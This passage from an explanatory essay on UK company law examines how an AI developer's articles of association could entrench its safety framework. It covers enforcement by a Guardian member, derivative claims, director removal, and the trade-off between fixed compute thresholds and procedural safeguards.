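Without Article 7, a court might treat a breach of the framework as a wrong to the company that only the company could pursue. The effect of the ban on ratification is less certain because of the rules on enforcement.

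### Enforcing the articles

The Guardian's best claim is under section 33, which makes the constitution bind the company and its members as if they had all promised to observe it. If the company plans to release a model without running the tests in its framework, the Guardian can ask a court for an injunction. The Guardian has to act before the release, because a later order to withdraw the model may come too late, and withdrawal is impossible if anyone can download it.

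Article 7 helps because it gives the Guardian these rights as a member, and courts may refuse to enforce rights held in any other role.

Directors have their own duty to obey the articles, under section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006*. That duty may also cover the framework, because the official notes define the constitution, for this purpose, to include decisions taken in accordance with the articles. Article 2 requires the company to follow the framework, so the duty doesn't have to rest on that definition.

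The directors owe this duty to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues, so it is unlikely to sue its own members. Compensation also depends largely on what the company lost, and a release that broke the framework may have been profitable. The duty is most likely to matter after a disaster, when a liquidator or a new owner wants to recover the company's losses from the people who caused them. Directors who know this have some reason to follow the framework and to keep records showing that they did.

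A member can also sue on the company's behalf by bringing a derivative claim. Under sections 260 to 264 of the *Companies Act 2006*, any member can start one, however few shares it holds and even if it joined after the breach, but it needs the court's permission to continue. The judge first looks only at the member's evidence and dismisses the claim if the case is weak. Otherwise, the judge can ask the company for evidence before deciding whether to give permission.

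The judge must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. In an ordinary company, a claim over a profitable breach would often fail this test. Article 1 should help, because success would then mean achieving the company's purpose, and a director who put safety first might well want to sue.

The judge must also refuse permission if the members have properly ratified the breach, meaning they voted to forgive it. Votes held by the directors who committed the breach, or by people connected with them, do not count towards ratification. In the example, this would exclude the founders' 400 votes and leave 601. The investors hold 500 of those, so they could ratify the breach alone if they were not connected with the directors.

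Article 7 is meant to prevent this by requiring the Guardian's consent, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept such a limit on ratification. If the breach concerns a missing consent, the Guardian can also rely on the exception for acts that need a special majority, which Quinn Emanuel's *Derivative Claims Demystified* lists among the traditional limits on majority rule. Without that exception, 501 votes could ratify an act that 900 votes could not have authorised, which would be odd.

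### What the articles cannot do

#### Keep directors in office

Under section 168 of the Act, members can dismiss any director by ordinary resolution (more than half of the votes cast), "notwithstanding anything in any agreement" with that director. In the example, the investors hold 500 of the 1,001 votes, so they need the support of only one staff shareholder with a single share.

LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?* notes that no article can exclude the members' right to remove a director. The members must give 28 days' notice and vote at a meeting, not by written resolution. The director can speak at the meeting and may be entitled to compensation. These steps delay the investors by about a month.

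Extra votes can still make dismissal impossible in practice, as they did in *Bushell v Faith*. The articles could give the Guardian as many votes as all the other members together on any motion to remove one named safety director. The motion would need more than half the votes, so it would fail even if every other member supported it. Investors might accept this for one board seat but probably not for all.

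Section 168 doesn't stop the articles from adding other ways to remove a director, so they could let the Guardian remove one who had broken Article 2. This would be a strong sanction, and new investors would probably bargain hard to leave it out.

If the investors replace the board, the new directors take office under the same articles. They must follow the framework and ask the Guardian before weakening it. They can also tell the Guardian, truthfully or not, that the company cannot survive unless the framework is weakened.

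#### Undo deals with outsiders

Section 40 of the Act protects outsiders who deal with the company in good faith, so if the directors sold a frontier model in breach of Article 5, the buyer would normally keep it.

The protection is narrower for insiders. Under section 41, the company can usually cancel a deal that breaks its constitution if the other party is one of its directors or someone connected with a director. If the founders sold the model to their own new company, it could therefore try to reverse the sale. But the founders control the board, and the company can lose the right to cancel by approving the deal afterwards.

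Outsiders also have less protection when they deal with a charity. A developer that was itself a charity could hold on to its models more firmly, but it could not pay shareholders a return.

#### Let the public sue

The constitution gives rights only to the company and its members. A person harmed by a model could sue for the harm itself, for example in negligence, but could not treat the company's failure to follow Article 2 as a breach of a promise to them.

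A company can get round this by promising a charity or public body, in a separate contract, that it will follow its framework. Unlike the promise in *Punt v. Symons*, this one would not restrict the company's power to change its articles, so a court would be freer to order the company to keep it.

#### Dilute the directors' legal duties

The Chartered Governance Institute explains that articles cannot weaken directors' statutory duties except where the Act permits it. The Act permits articles to restrict how directors use their judgement, so Article 3 can make them wait for the Guardian's consent. But even if a founder wanted directors simply to apply the framework without thinking for themselves, the articles could not excuse them for carelessly approving a test they should have known was useless.

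### Technical thresholds or procedure?

The model articles protect a process for changing the framework and contain no technical thresholds. Some founders would prefer to write the thresholds into the articles. For example, an article might require the company to apply its strictest safeguards to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

A numerical limit, such as the 15% limit on Reuters' shareholders, is easy to check, and directors cannot interpret it away. Governments and rival developers could also rely more on a promise that did not depend on anyone's judgement. The protection a procedure gives depends on the people who operate it. If the Guardian agrees to one small weakening of the framework every year, little may be left after ten years, even though the company has obeyed every article.

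But numbers about AI go out of date quickly. Suppose better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with a sixteenth of the calculations, about 6 × 10²⁴. The article would then miss models as capable as those it was written for and cover only far more dangerous ones. Developers revise their own frameworks often for similar reasons. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and its third version in September 2025.

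An outdated threshold in the articles is also hard to tighten. Lowering it would take a special resolution, which needs 751 votes. The founders, the staff and the Guardian have 501 between them, so the investors could block the change. An article meant to restrain investors would then protect them from stricter rules. If the threshold were set under Article 3 instead, the directors could lower it at their next meeting.

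One answer is to have a number in the articles expire after a set period, such as three years, unless the members and the Guardian renew it. This prevents old rules from accumulating, but it also lets either the members or the Guardian end a rule by waiting and refusing to renew it.

A developer with outside investors would do better to entrench procedures, along with a few limits defined by harm rather than by a particular test. An article could forbid the company to release a model that it has reason to believe would give substantial help to somebody trying to cause mass casualties. That limit would still make sense after every current test had become obsolete, but it would be harder to enforce than a numerical limit because the company and the Guardian could disagree about what counts as substantial help. The company would have to set out in its framework how it measures substantial help,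 and it would need the Guardian's consent to make that measure more lenient.
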